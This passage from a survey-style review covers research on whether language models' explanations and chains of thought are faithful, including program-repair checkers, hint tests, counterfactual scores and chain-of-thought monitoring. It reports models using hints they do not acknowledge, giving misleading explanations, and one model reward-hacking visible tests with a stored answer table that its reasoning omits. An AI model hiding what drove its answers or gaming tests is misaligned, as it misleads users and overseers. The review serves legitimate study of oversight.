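Developers often have no correct diagnosis with which to compare an explanation. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, therefore built MetaReJ, which changes the buggy program and looks for contradictions in what the model then writes. Applied to the averaging function, it would work as follows:

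1. It creates variants with the same bug, for example by storing `len(xs)` as `n` before dividing by `n`. It also creates variants with a different bug, such as dividing by `len(xs) + 1`, which gives wrong averages but does not crash on an empty list. It then runs the tests and keeps a same-bug variant only if it fails the same tests as the original, and a different-bug variant only if it fails different ones.
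2. It shows the model the original program, the model's patch and one variant, and asks how to fix the variant.
3. It asks the same model whether each new explanation would also fix the original program. The answer should be yes for the same bug and no for a different one.
4. It gives each wrong answer a score of 1 and each "not sure" a score of 0.5, then takes the average.

With $N$ variants of each kind, and $v_i$ and $w_i$ as the scores for the same-bug and different-bug variants, the average is

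$$V = \frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\right)$$

The researchers use five variants of each kind and flag the original explanation if $V$ is above 0.5. For example, if the model gives five wrong answers and one "not sure", $V$ is 5.5 ÷ 10 = 0.55, so MetaReJ flags the explanation.

The method was tested on 1,756 explanations from three repair systems. Annotators judged each one using the bug report, the tests and the developer's fix, and found that 69.3% were wrong. Two of the systems used CodeLlama 13B and the third used GPT-4o, so this figure is not an estimate for current agents.

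The researchers measured MetaReJ's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, among other measures. Let $TP$ and $FP$ be the numbers of wrong and correct explanations that it flags, and $FN$ and $TN$ the numbers of wrong and correct ones that it passes:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect detector scores 1, and random flagging scores about 0.

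| Repair system | Wrong explanations | Precision | Recall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 377 of 431 (87.5%) | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| ReInFix | 406 of 711 (57.1%) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| MORepair | 434 of 614 (70.7%) | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

The average precision was 0.92, the average recall 0.64 and the average correlation 0.39. The precision is less impressive than it looks because most of the explanations were wrong. A program that flagged every ThinkRepair explanation would have a precision of 0.875. The table also implies that about 72% of the ThinkRepair explanations that MetaReJ passed were wrong, as were about 42% for ReInFix and 50% for MORepair. MetaReJ's verdict is therefore fairly good evidence when it flags an explanation as wrong but weak evidence when it passes one as correct.

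MetaReJ most often misses a wrong explanation when the model's answers about it are consistent. In one example, a Java function that generates random text failed to handle a missing or empty list of permitted characters. ThinkRepair incorrectly attributed the bug to a condition that tested whether two numbers were both 0, and proposed testing whether either was 0. When MetaReJ presented a rewritten version with the same bug, ThinkRepair gave the same wrong diagnosis and confirmed that it applied to the original. For a variant with a different bug, it gave a different explanation and correctly answered that this one did not apply to the original. MetaReJ did not flag the wrong explanation because these answers were consistent.

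Another limitation is that MetaReJ does not use the original explanation. The prompts that Nguyen Tung and colleagues print contain the original program, the patch, the variants and the new explanations. Replacing the original explanation without changing the patch would not change the score. MetaReJ tests whether the model reasons consistently about the bug, which is indirect evidence about whether an explanation identifies that bug. It does not test whether the explanation describes the patch. The claim about an empty-list check would probably pass, because the model understood why the function crashed.

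### Reconstructing the problem with RETRACE

Another way to check a patch is to work out what problem it solves without looking at the original bug report. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called RETRACE. The system uses the agent's own language model and the record of the agent's work, including the files the agent read and the reasoning it wrote.

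1. Working forwards, the model reads the bug report and the record, but not the patch. It writes out the evidence the agent found, a chain of reasoning and the repair that the agent intended.
2. Working backwards, the model reads the patch and a version of the record with the bug report removed. It describes the problem that the patch appears to solve.
3. The model compares this description with the real bug report and labels them "Same", "Partial" or "Different". It considers what goes wrong, when it happens and how the program should behave afterwards.
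4. The model compares the patch with the intended repair from the first step. It then either submits the patch or tells the agent to revise the patch, the reasoning or both.

After a revision, RETRACE repeats the check until it accepts the patch or reaches a fixed limit.

Suppose the bug report asked that the averaging function raise a clear error when the list is empty. The model might infer from the patch that an empty list caused a crash and should return 0. The label would be "Partial", because the patch addresses the right case but produces the wrong behaviour. Hiding the bug report matters because a model that knew about the requested error might assume the patch raises it.

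If the report had specified 0, the label would be "Same", whatever the agent claimed about adding a check. The comparison in the fourth step might reveal that the intended check is missing, but the patch could also pass because it behaves as intended.

Li and colleagues tested RETRACE on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with tests. Using GPT-5 mini, the agent solved 56.2% of the issues without RETRACE and 63.2% with it. Using MiniMax M2.5, it solved 75.8% and 79.4%. Self-Refine, an ordinary review in which the model sees the bug report and the patch together, lowered the agent's unaided results by 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points. On a random sample of 120 of the issues, GPT-5 mini solved 60 without RETRACE, 68 with either the forward or the backward step alone, and 73 with the full system.

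The researchers also tested OpenHands, a different agent program, on the same 120 issues. GPT-5 mini solved 45 issues with no review, 64 with Self-Refine and 68 with RETRACE, so most of the gain could have come from any kind of review. MiniMax M2.5 solved 75, 77 and 84, so RETRACE had a clearer advantage over Self-Refine with that model. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so differences of a few issues could be chance. They report how many issues the agents solved, but not how often the labels were correct.

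RETRACE mainly tests whether the patch addresses the reported bug. Its comparison with the intended repair also tests whether the agent's reasoning describes the change. But the rationale it compares with the patch is a new text that the model assembles from the record as a logical argument, and the agent may never have connected the evidence in that way. Li and colleagues state that they do not claim to recover the true cause of a failure when they diagnose a mismatch.

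### Whether the reasoning produced the patch

None of these methods alone shows what caused a patch. A description can match the code because the model wrote it after reading the code, and a correct diagnosis may have played no part in the repair. To test for a causal effect, a researcher has to change the reasoning and have the model write the patch again.

For the averaging function, the researcher could start the model's reasoning with "add a check for an empty list" in 100 runs and "make sure the divisor is at least 1" in another 100. If the first version produced more patches with that check, the plan would have influenced the form of the patch. Changing the diagnosis would be less informative. If the reasoning blamed zeros in the list but the model still fixed the empty-list crash, the model might have worked out the bug again from the function.

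*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) traced false claims in coding agents' reasoning and found that most did not affect the final patch. Correcting the faulty claims resolved only 22 of 188 failed attempts. On average, the resulting fixes made up 40.1% of the lines that had to change for a correct patch. Some of the remaining faults were in edits never mentioned in the reasoning, and others were in edits that contradicted it. A reviewer who checked every claim in the reasoning would therefore spend time on many harmless errors and still miss faults in the patch.

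The reasoning may still have been useful. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, had six reasoning models write programs with fewer reasoning steps. With 10–30% fewer steps, the models often still succeeded on standard tasks they had previously solved, but their success on hard tasks fell significantly. Models also depend more on written steps when a mathematics problem is difficult. However, the experiment measured whether the programs worked, not whether they followed the reasoning.

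Reasoning can also omit the method that the code uses. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model learned through reinforcement learning to pass visible tests by storing the expected answers in a table. Many of its programs failed hidden tests, which showed that they did not solve the task. The table was visible in the code, but the model's reasoning often contained only general remarks about debugging.

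## Whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model

A reader who knows what an answer depended on can predict how the model will answer a similar question. The counterfactual test uses this idea to check an explanation without looking inside the model:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Change one thing in the question and ask again.
3. If the answer changes, check whether the new explanation mentions what changed.

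In an invented example, a model reads that a woman is carrying a violin case and answers that she is probably a musician. When the researcher changes the text to "an empty violin case", the model answers that she probably isn't, and explains that people carry cases for many reasons. The explanation is sensible but omits the word "empty", which reversed the answer. A reader who had only this explanation would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without that word.

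Here the model's new answer can be right or wrong, as long as the explanation accounts for the change, whereas in the altered logic puzzles the answer had to change in the right way.

### Hints that models use but do not mention

Turpin and colleagues applied this idea to chains of thought in 2023. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they biased prompts toward one answer by adding features such as an authority's opinion or worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. These features changed the models' answers to hard reasoning questions, but the chains of thought did not mention them. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the researchers compared similar cases in which the written reasoning stayed roughly the same while the answer changed, so the reasoning could not be the whole cause of the answer.

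In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that hidden information can influence many small choices as the model writes, so an explanation can omit a hint without containing any logical errors for a reader to find.

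Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that add text to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

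| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

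The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. Nearly all the chains seem to have mentioned the professor, but Claude classified only about half as relying on the opinion. A model can therefore mention an influence without presenting it as a reason for its answer. Results varied by model, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

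Young also searched for keywords separately in the chain of thought and in the reply to the user. On average, about 87.5% of the chains contained an acknowledgement of the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked only for an answer, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the reply usually can't tell that the hint mattered.

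### Hint tests on newer models

In *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), all 30 models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, followed some hints to wrong answers, although the newer Claude models did so less often than those in the 2025 study. A human designed the experiments, and an automated research system developed at Redwood Research ran them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, but it often followed grading code that appeared to have leaked into the prompt. The paper disputes Anthropic's claim, made in its reports on new models, that recent Claude models use such hints too rarely for the test to be informative.

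All 30 models acknowledged hints more often when the hint was wrong than when it was right, as DeepSeek-R1 did on Cornish and Rogers's logic puzzles. The median gap was 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because a model that fails a question once may solve it on a second attempt without using the hint. Excluding questions that a model sometimes solved unaided reduced the gap to 19 points. A user is therefore less likely to learn about a hint when it is correct, and a user who doesn't learn about it would not know that the model might fail on a similar question without one.

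The newest GPT models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged them. But the researchers could read only summaries of these models' reasoning, which may have left out acknowledgements in the full chain of thought.

The figures also depend on the judge. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, far above the 39% from 2025, and the rate in the Redwood experiment was also much higher. When Claude 3 Opus replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge of the Redwood transcripts, the rate fell close to the 2025 figure.

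One transcript shows how the two judges could disagree. The question was what a doctor should do when a mentally competent 87-year-old woman refuses insulin, and grading code in the prompt pointed to option B, asking a court to appoint a guardian. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought argued at length for option C, respecting her refusal. At one point it said, "since the internal function says 'B', I'll go with that", but it ended up choosing C. The model then answered B, and its visible explanation presented a guardian as a prudent safeguard without mentioning the code. Claude Opus 4.8 counted the reasoning as faithful because it mentioned the code and the answer depended on it. Claude 3 Opus did not, because the chain had argued against using the code. A reader would need the chain of thought to find the likely cause of the answer, because the visible explanation gave only a medical argument.

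A hint can also make the rest of the reasoning matter less to the answer. In a test from *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Qwen3-1.7B judged whether people had behaved badly in everyday disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of its final answer. With a hint, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time.

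An explanation that leaves out a hint can still be accurate in what it does say. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness in these tests to explanations being incomplete.

### Explanations that mention everything

A model could pass the counterfactual test by repeating the whole question in its explanation, because it would then mention whatever the researcher had changed. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, use a score that avoids this problem. They insert a random adjective or adverb into a question and record two things. Let $I$ be 1 if the word changes the model's answer and 0 if not, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if not. The original counterfactual test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how often the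 explanation mentions a word that mattered:

$$\text{CT} = E(M \mid I = 1)$$

The newer score, called phi-CCT, is the correlation between mention and influence:

$$\text{phi-CCT} = \operatorname{corr}(M, I)$$

To score well, an explanation has to mention influential words more often than words that made no difference. With $n_{11}$ as the number of influential words that the explanations mention, $n_{10}$ as the number of influential words they omit, and $n_{01}$ and $n_{00}$ as the same counts for words without influence, the correlation is

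$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

The following invented example has 100 inserted words, of which 20 change the answer.

| Style of explanation | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | CT | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 16 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 80% | 0.46 |
| Long | 19 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 95% | 0.20 |
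| Repeats the question | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | None, because mentions never vary |

The long explanations do better on the original test, but they tell a reader less about which words mattered.

An earlier version of the correlation uses the size of the change in the model's answer probabilities instead of $I$. Many companies do not disclose these probabilities. Siegel and colleagues found that phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the earlier version across their experiments, while the original test accounted for 6%.

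They tested 62 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on three sets of commonsense questions. Larger models generally scored higher. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models mentioned more of the influential words and fewer of the other words. Half of the models were trained to follow instructions. The other half were the same models without that training, and they imitated explanations written by people. Neither group was consistently better. On two of the three question sets, the human examples were short, so the models that imitated them mentioned fewer words of both kinds. On the third, the examples were long, and these models mentioned more of both. Asking for concise or comprehensive explanations had a similar effect, so a higher score on the original test may reflect only a longer explanation.

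The trend with size does not prove that larger models report their own processing more accurately. Siegel and colleagues point out that if a question has one natural solution, a model that solves it that way can give a faithful explanation just by writing what a person would find plausible. The same model might fail to explain a decision it made in an unusual way. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning. This is compatible with the trend, because an explanation can be right about what influenced the answer without having affected the answer itself.

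The score is also limited because it counts the statement "the word 'empty' is irrelevant" as a mention and misses synonyms. It also treats a word as unimportant if the question contained another sufficient reason for the same answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more generally that tests based on altering the input do not suit explanations that models write about themselves, and notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate.

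### Detecting the use of a clue

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tests whether a reader could tell from the chain of thought that a model used a hint, whereas the hint tests check whether the model admits it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

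METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, a note about a software change gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. METR measured how well each model could work out a clue without writing anything. The models could easily work out the clues from Anthropic's earlier tests this way, so they had no need to write about them.

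METR used a looser standard than acknowledgement, passing a chain of thought if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model invented the dream, but a reader can still follow the calculation, so the chain passes. Across 21,272 responses to clues that the models could not work out without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed this standard. When METR counted only chains that mentioned the clue as faithful, the models were not reliably faithful, even on complex clues.

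OpenAI's o3 then read the problems and the responses, without the clues, and decided whether each model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the cases where a model had not. It still detected about 99% of the cases where the clue needed no written reasoning.

These results are strong evidence that a chain of thought can be useful to a reader even when it leaves out the hint. But the task favoured the detector. The responses with clues came from problems the model could not solve, and those without came from problems it could solve at least occasionally, so a failed attempt followed by a correct answer would reveal that the model had used a clue. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, although it also tried prompts designed to make them hide this. False alarms would matter more in ordinary use.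 If only one response in 100 relied on a clue, about four in five of the responses flagged by a detector with these error rates would be false alarms.

### Predicting answers to related questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers. They give a model a case, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and collect its answer and explanation. They then choose a similar case from the same data that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol. Five other models predict the first model's answer to this new case, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the score is

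$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

NSG stands for Normalized Simulatability Gain. For example, if explanations raise the share of correct predictions from 80% to 86%, they gain 6 of the 20 available percentage points, so the score is 0.3. A long explanation does not score higher for mentioning everything unless this improves the predictions.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped a reader predict the model, with scores from 11% to 37%. Chains of thought gave similar results to explanations written for the user. Faithfulness rose with size in the Qwen 3 family and tended to rise with size in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among the closed models.

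An explanation could help a reader predict a model's answers because it describes a sensible way to decide the case, without describing how the model decided. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another family's explanations |
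|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predict its answers more than another model's did, which suggests that models have some access to their own criteria. But the advantage was small, since another model's explanations provided about 90% of the benefit even though that model had no information about how the first one reached its answers. Most of the benefit is therefore evidence that models decide such cases in similar ways, not that they can describe their own processing.

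Some explanations also mislead. All five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading 5–15% of the explanations, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so its stated principle could not have been the deciding factor in both cases. Explanations of such moral dilemmas were the least useful, with an average score of 6%, while those of diabetes predictions scored 43%.

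Mayne and colleagues present their method as a replacement for hint tests, which they expect to stop working as models improve. The Redwood results suggest that hint tests still work. The two kinds of test also measure different things, since an explanation can help a reader predict the model in most related cases and still omit a hint that would have changed the answer. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average score gives no guarantee about the worst cases.

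### What people gain from reading

The predictors in these experiments were language models, and people may gain less from the same text. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, readers did little better than guessing at identifying the sentence that a later one depended on, even though they had a bonus for doing well and saw how the later sentence would change. Readers with a background in science or technology did no better, nor did those who knew about AI or spent longer on a question.

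The average combines very different results for the two models. Readers were right 37.8% of the time on text from DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% on text from Qwen-3, below the 25% expected from guessing. Ordinary reading habits may therefore help readers slightly with one model and mislead them with another. The test had only about 25 questions for each model, so a few unusual questions could account for some of the difference.

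In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues studied whether reasoning text helps people solve problems. In their preregistered study, 559 participants each worked on ten problems in the style of the American law school admission test. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the full reasoning before the answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning alongside the answer.

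People who saw summaries did no better than those who saw only the answer, but they trusted the model more and found it more pleasant to use. With an open model that wrote at length, people who saw the full reasoning did worse. All the groups greatly overestimated how well they had done. The analysis linked this overestimation to how pleasant people found the system, not to how much they trusted it. The study did not test whether the text was faithful.

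Length and structure may be part of the difficulty. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find errors in a chain of thought. Several found it too long, and some could not connect premises to conclusions when the model went back and corrected itself.

### Model judges and expert labels

Language models can read far more reasoning than people can, so researchers often use them to judge it. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 11 ways to detect unfaithful reasoning, including two random or fluency-based baselines. They collected over 1,000 chains of thought from four models on logic, factual, mathematical and biological questions. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful and discussed their disagreements.

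The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines its precision $P$ and recall $R$ at finding the chains that the experts had labelled unfaithful:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The table averages their results over the four subjects, with a maximum of 100.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 39.8 | 24.6 |
| Remove steps | 37.1 | 35.2 |
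| Cut the chain short | 45.4 | 36.5 |
| Add mistakes | 52.1 | 37.6 |
| Model judges each step | 64.0 | 45.2 |
| Model judges the whole chain | 72.2 | 52.3 |

Model judges did best, especially when they assessed the whole chain. A judge that looks for errors step by step can mistake an error in faithful reasoning for unfaithfulness. Every method in the table except removing steps did clearly worse on the two closed models. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful text.

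The comparison is biased towards the judges, because the experts also labelled the chains by reading them. They looked for signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations, but did not test whether the text had affected the answer. If a chain were complete and well argued, but the model would have given the same answer without it, the experts would probably label it faithful. A deletion test that correctly flagged the chain would then be marked wrong. The scores therefore show that model judges agree with expert readers, but not that the judges can detect a missing causal link. Shen and colleagues plan to check whether the visible signs match what happens inside the models.

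A judge's ranking also depends on the task. *C2-Faith* (2026) replaces one step in a chain with a step that does not follow. A DeepSeek model was best at recognising that a given step did not follow, while o4-mini was best at finding the faulty step in a full chain. The recognition task contained only faulty steps, so a judge that rejected every step would have scored perfectly.

### Measuring influence by repeated sampling

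*Legibility is Not Interpretability* tests model judges against measured influence instead of human labels. The researchers cut a chain of thought before a given step and let the model finish it 50 times, then did the same with the step included. If $s$ is the text before the step, $a$ is the step and $y^*$ is the model's original answer, the influence of the step is

$$A(s, a) = P(y^* \mid s, a) - P(y^* \mid s)$$

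Unlike a deletion test, this method leaves the model's text unaltered and lets the model continue from it. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup. This did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. A similar-looking later sentence, which suggested an error in the coordinates of point A, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

A step can score zero even when the answer depends on it. If the model would almost always write the same calculation next anyway, including it does not change the expected answer.

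The researchers counted a step as influential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 0.1. On mathematics problems, only about 2% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B without its reasoning mode met this standard. Judges with up to 32 billion parameters rated the steps from the text alone, and the researchers scored how well each judge ranked influential steps above the others. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because 50 samples give only an estimate. The researchers therefore calculated a realistic ceiling. The best judge's score was about a ninth of this ceiling on one set of problems and a sixth on another.

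Training judges on measured examples helped, but mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Trained judges scored 0.28–0.30 on these solutions, about half the ceiling of roughly 0.6. On solutions with correct answers, they scored only 0.065–0.10, with a ceiling of 0.51–0.64. They may have done better on wrong answers partly because the influential step was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to spot. Larger trained judges were not much better than smaller ones, which suggests that the text contains little of the missing information.

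The model's internal state may contain more information about which reasoning steps matter than its written reasoning does. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) defines a step's importance by what happens when researchers remove it, and looks for that importance in the activations instead of the words.

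## How training produces and reduces empty explanations

A model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to how it reached its answer, partly because of how developers train it. Models first learn to imitate text, and many then go through reinforcement learning, which usually rewards only the final answer. Puduppully and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model that skipped fine-tuning on worked solutions, received rewards for correct answers in the right format, regardless of what its reasoning contained.

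Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, use a reward of this kind. For a question $q$ and a response $o$, it is

$$R(q, o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } o \text{ contains the correct final answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On the earlier bakery problem, a solution that calculates 72, 28 and 7 receives a reward of 1, and so does one that restates the question three times and then answers 7.

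The training method gives every token in a response the same credit. A correct answer therefore makes every sentence before it more likely, including the useless ones, and a wrong answer makes them all less likely. If a sentence has no effect on the chance of a correct answer, these changes should roughly cancel out, and the model will keep writing it about as often as before.

Models produce some of this text before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero. The base model already produced phrases such as "Aha" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero produced them more often, but its responses with such phrases were not necessarily more accurate than those without.

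### Dividing a penalty by the length of the response

R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, which many people took as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that some of this growth may come from the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each question, and GRPO compares each response's reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

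$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of four responses are correct, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct response gets a score of 1 and each wrong one gets −1. GRPO then divides this score by the number of tokens in the response.

| Response | Score per token, 100 tokens | Score per token, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Wrong | −0.01 | −0.001 |

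When a penalty of 1 is divided by the length of a wrong answer, each token receives 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, dividing the reward by length favours short ones. A model cannot predict whether its answer will be right, but on questions it usually gets wrong, the overall effect should be longer answers.

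Liu and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length, so the division does no harm.

Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method. Responses grew longer under both as rewards rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test problems without hurting performance. Some of the extra length was therefore a side effect of GRPO's formula, although the researchers did not test whether the missing text had been empty.

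A reward can also favour a particular length directly. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a continuous score as the reward. The score tended to be lower for longer responses, even among responses to the same problem that were all correct or all wrong. Training on this score shortened responses by 35.2%, while training on a version fully corrected for length lengthened them by 33.6%. Neither change meant that shorter or longer answers were more likely to be correct.

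### Padding learned from examples

Models can also learn padding by imitation. Puduppully and colleagues tested this with their synthetic school mathematics problems, for which a program can determine which quantities each question needs. They trained one small model on solutions that calculated only those quantities, another on solutions that calculated every quantity in the problem, and a third on a mix of 10% the first kind and 90% the second. The table gives results for problems that need 15 operations.

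| Training solutions | Solutions with no unneeded steps | Unneeded quantities per solution |
|---|---|---|
| All concise | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| 90% padded | 73.9% | 1.20 |
| All padded | 40.2% | 2.45 |

The 40.2% figure makes the last model look more concise than it was, because 37.8% of the problems contained nothing to leave out. On the rest, the model wrote a concise solution only about 4% of the time.

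By the same calculation, the model trained with 10% concise examples wrote concise solutions to about 58% of the problems that allowed padding. The effect may be so large because the model always wrote the most likely next token. The padded examples calculated the quantities in a random order, so their probability was spread over many possible next steps.

In every problem used to train the concise model, the question asked for the quantity at the end of the chain of calculations. The researchers took new problems and changed only the question, asking for a different quantity. In the problem about manatees in a salt marsh, for example, they could ask how many of one organ each manatee has. The model tended to keep calculating until it reached the total for the whole marsh, as if it were answering the original question.

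Among correct answers to problems generated with 20 operations, changing the question raised the share with unneeded steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. The researchers reasonably conclude that a solution without unneeded steps does not prove that the model planned which steps it needed. But more than 90% of the correct answers in both versions still had no unneeded steps, so the model usually adapted to the new question.

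These small models learned only from this kind of text, and the padding consisted of valid calculations, not restatements or empty remarks. Still, the experiment shows that examples alone can teach a model to write steps the answer does not need. Developers can use the same process to reduce padding, as Zhao and colleagues did by training a model on its own pruned solutions.

### Faithfulness after reinforcement learning

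Han and colleagues tested how models at different stages of training responded to a planted wrong argument. Faithfulness was lower when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning than with supervised fine-tuning alone, but the full results are less clear. The table gives the percentage of faithful outputs.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
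| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

MiMo-7B stayed almost as faithful as the base model after reinforcement learning alone, and its faithfulness fell substantially only when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning. Olmo-3-7B's faithfulness fell about 4.5 points after fine-tuning alone and another 10.5 when reinforcement learning followed. The MiMo-7B comparison is imperfect because the researchers could use only 54% of the items for the version with reinforcement learning alone, compared with 72% for the version with both.

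Han and colleagues attribute the fall to what each kind of training rewards. Fine-tuning rewards the model for reproducing a whole coherent text, including the step from the reasoning to the answer, while reinforcement learning mainly rewards the right answer and format. Under reinforcement learning, a model therefore earns the full reward even if it drops a wrong argument without saying so and then gives the right answer.

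They also scored outputs from four distilled models with the reward for reasoning steps from Open-R1, an open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1. Outputs whose reasoning and answer were consistent averaged 0.63, and inconsistent ones averaged 0.67. But consistent outputs scored higher in two of the four models, so neither kind reliably scored higher. Selecting models for accuracy does not solve the problem either. When Han and colleagues controlled for the model and the task, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

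Basu and Chakraborty, by contrast, conclude from their deletion test that training with reinforcement learning is what makes individual steps matter. Nemotron-Ultra is an exception in their results. They list it as a model without such training, yet deleting a sentence changed its answers to school mathematics problems 88.7% of the time, slightly more often than for o4-mini. They also cite the fall that Han and colleagues found as a reason to reward faithfulness directly.

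Both findings could be true, since a model could need each of its steps and still fail to explain why it abandons a planted argument. But the comparison by Han and colleagues is better controlled, and it suggests that rewarding correct answers can make reasoning less faithful.

### Google's accidental penalty

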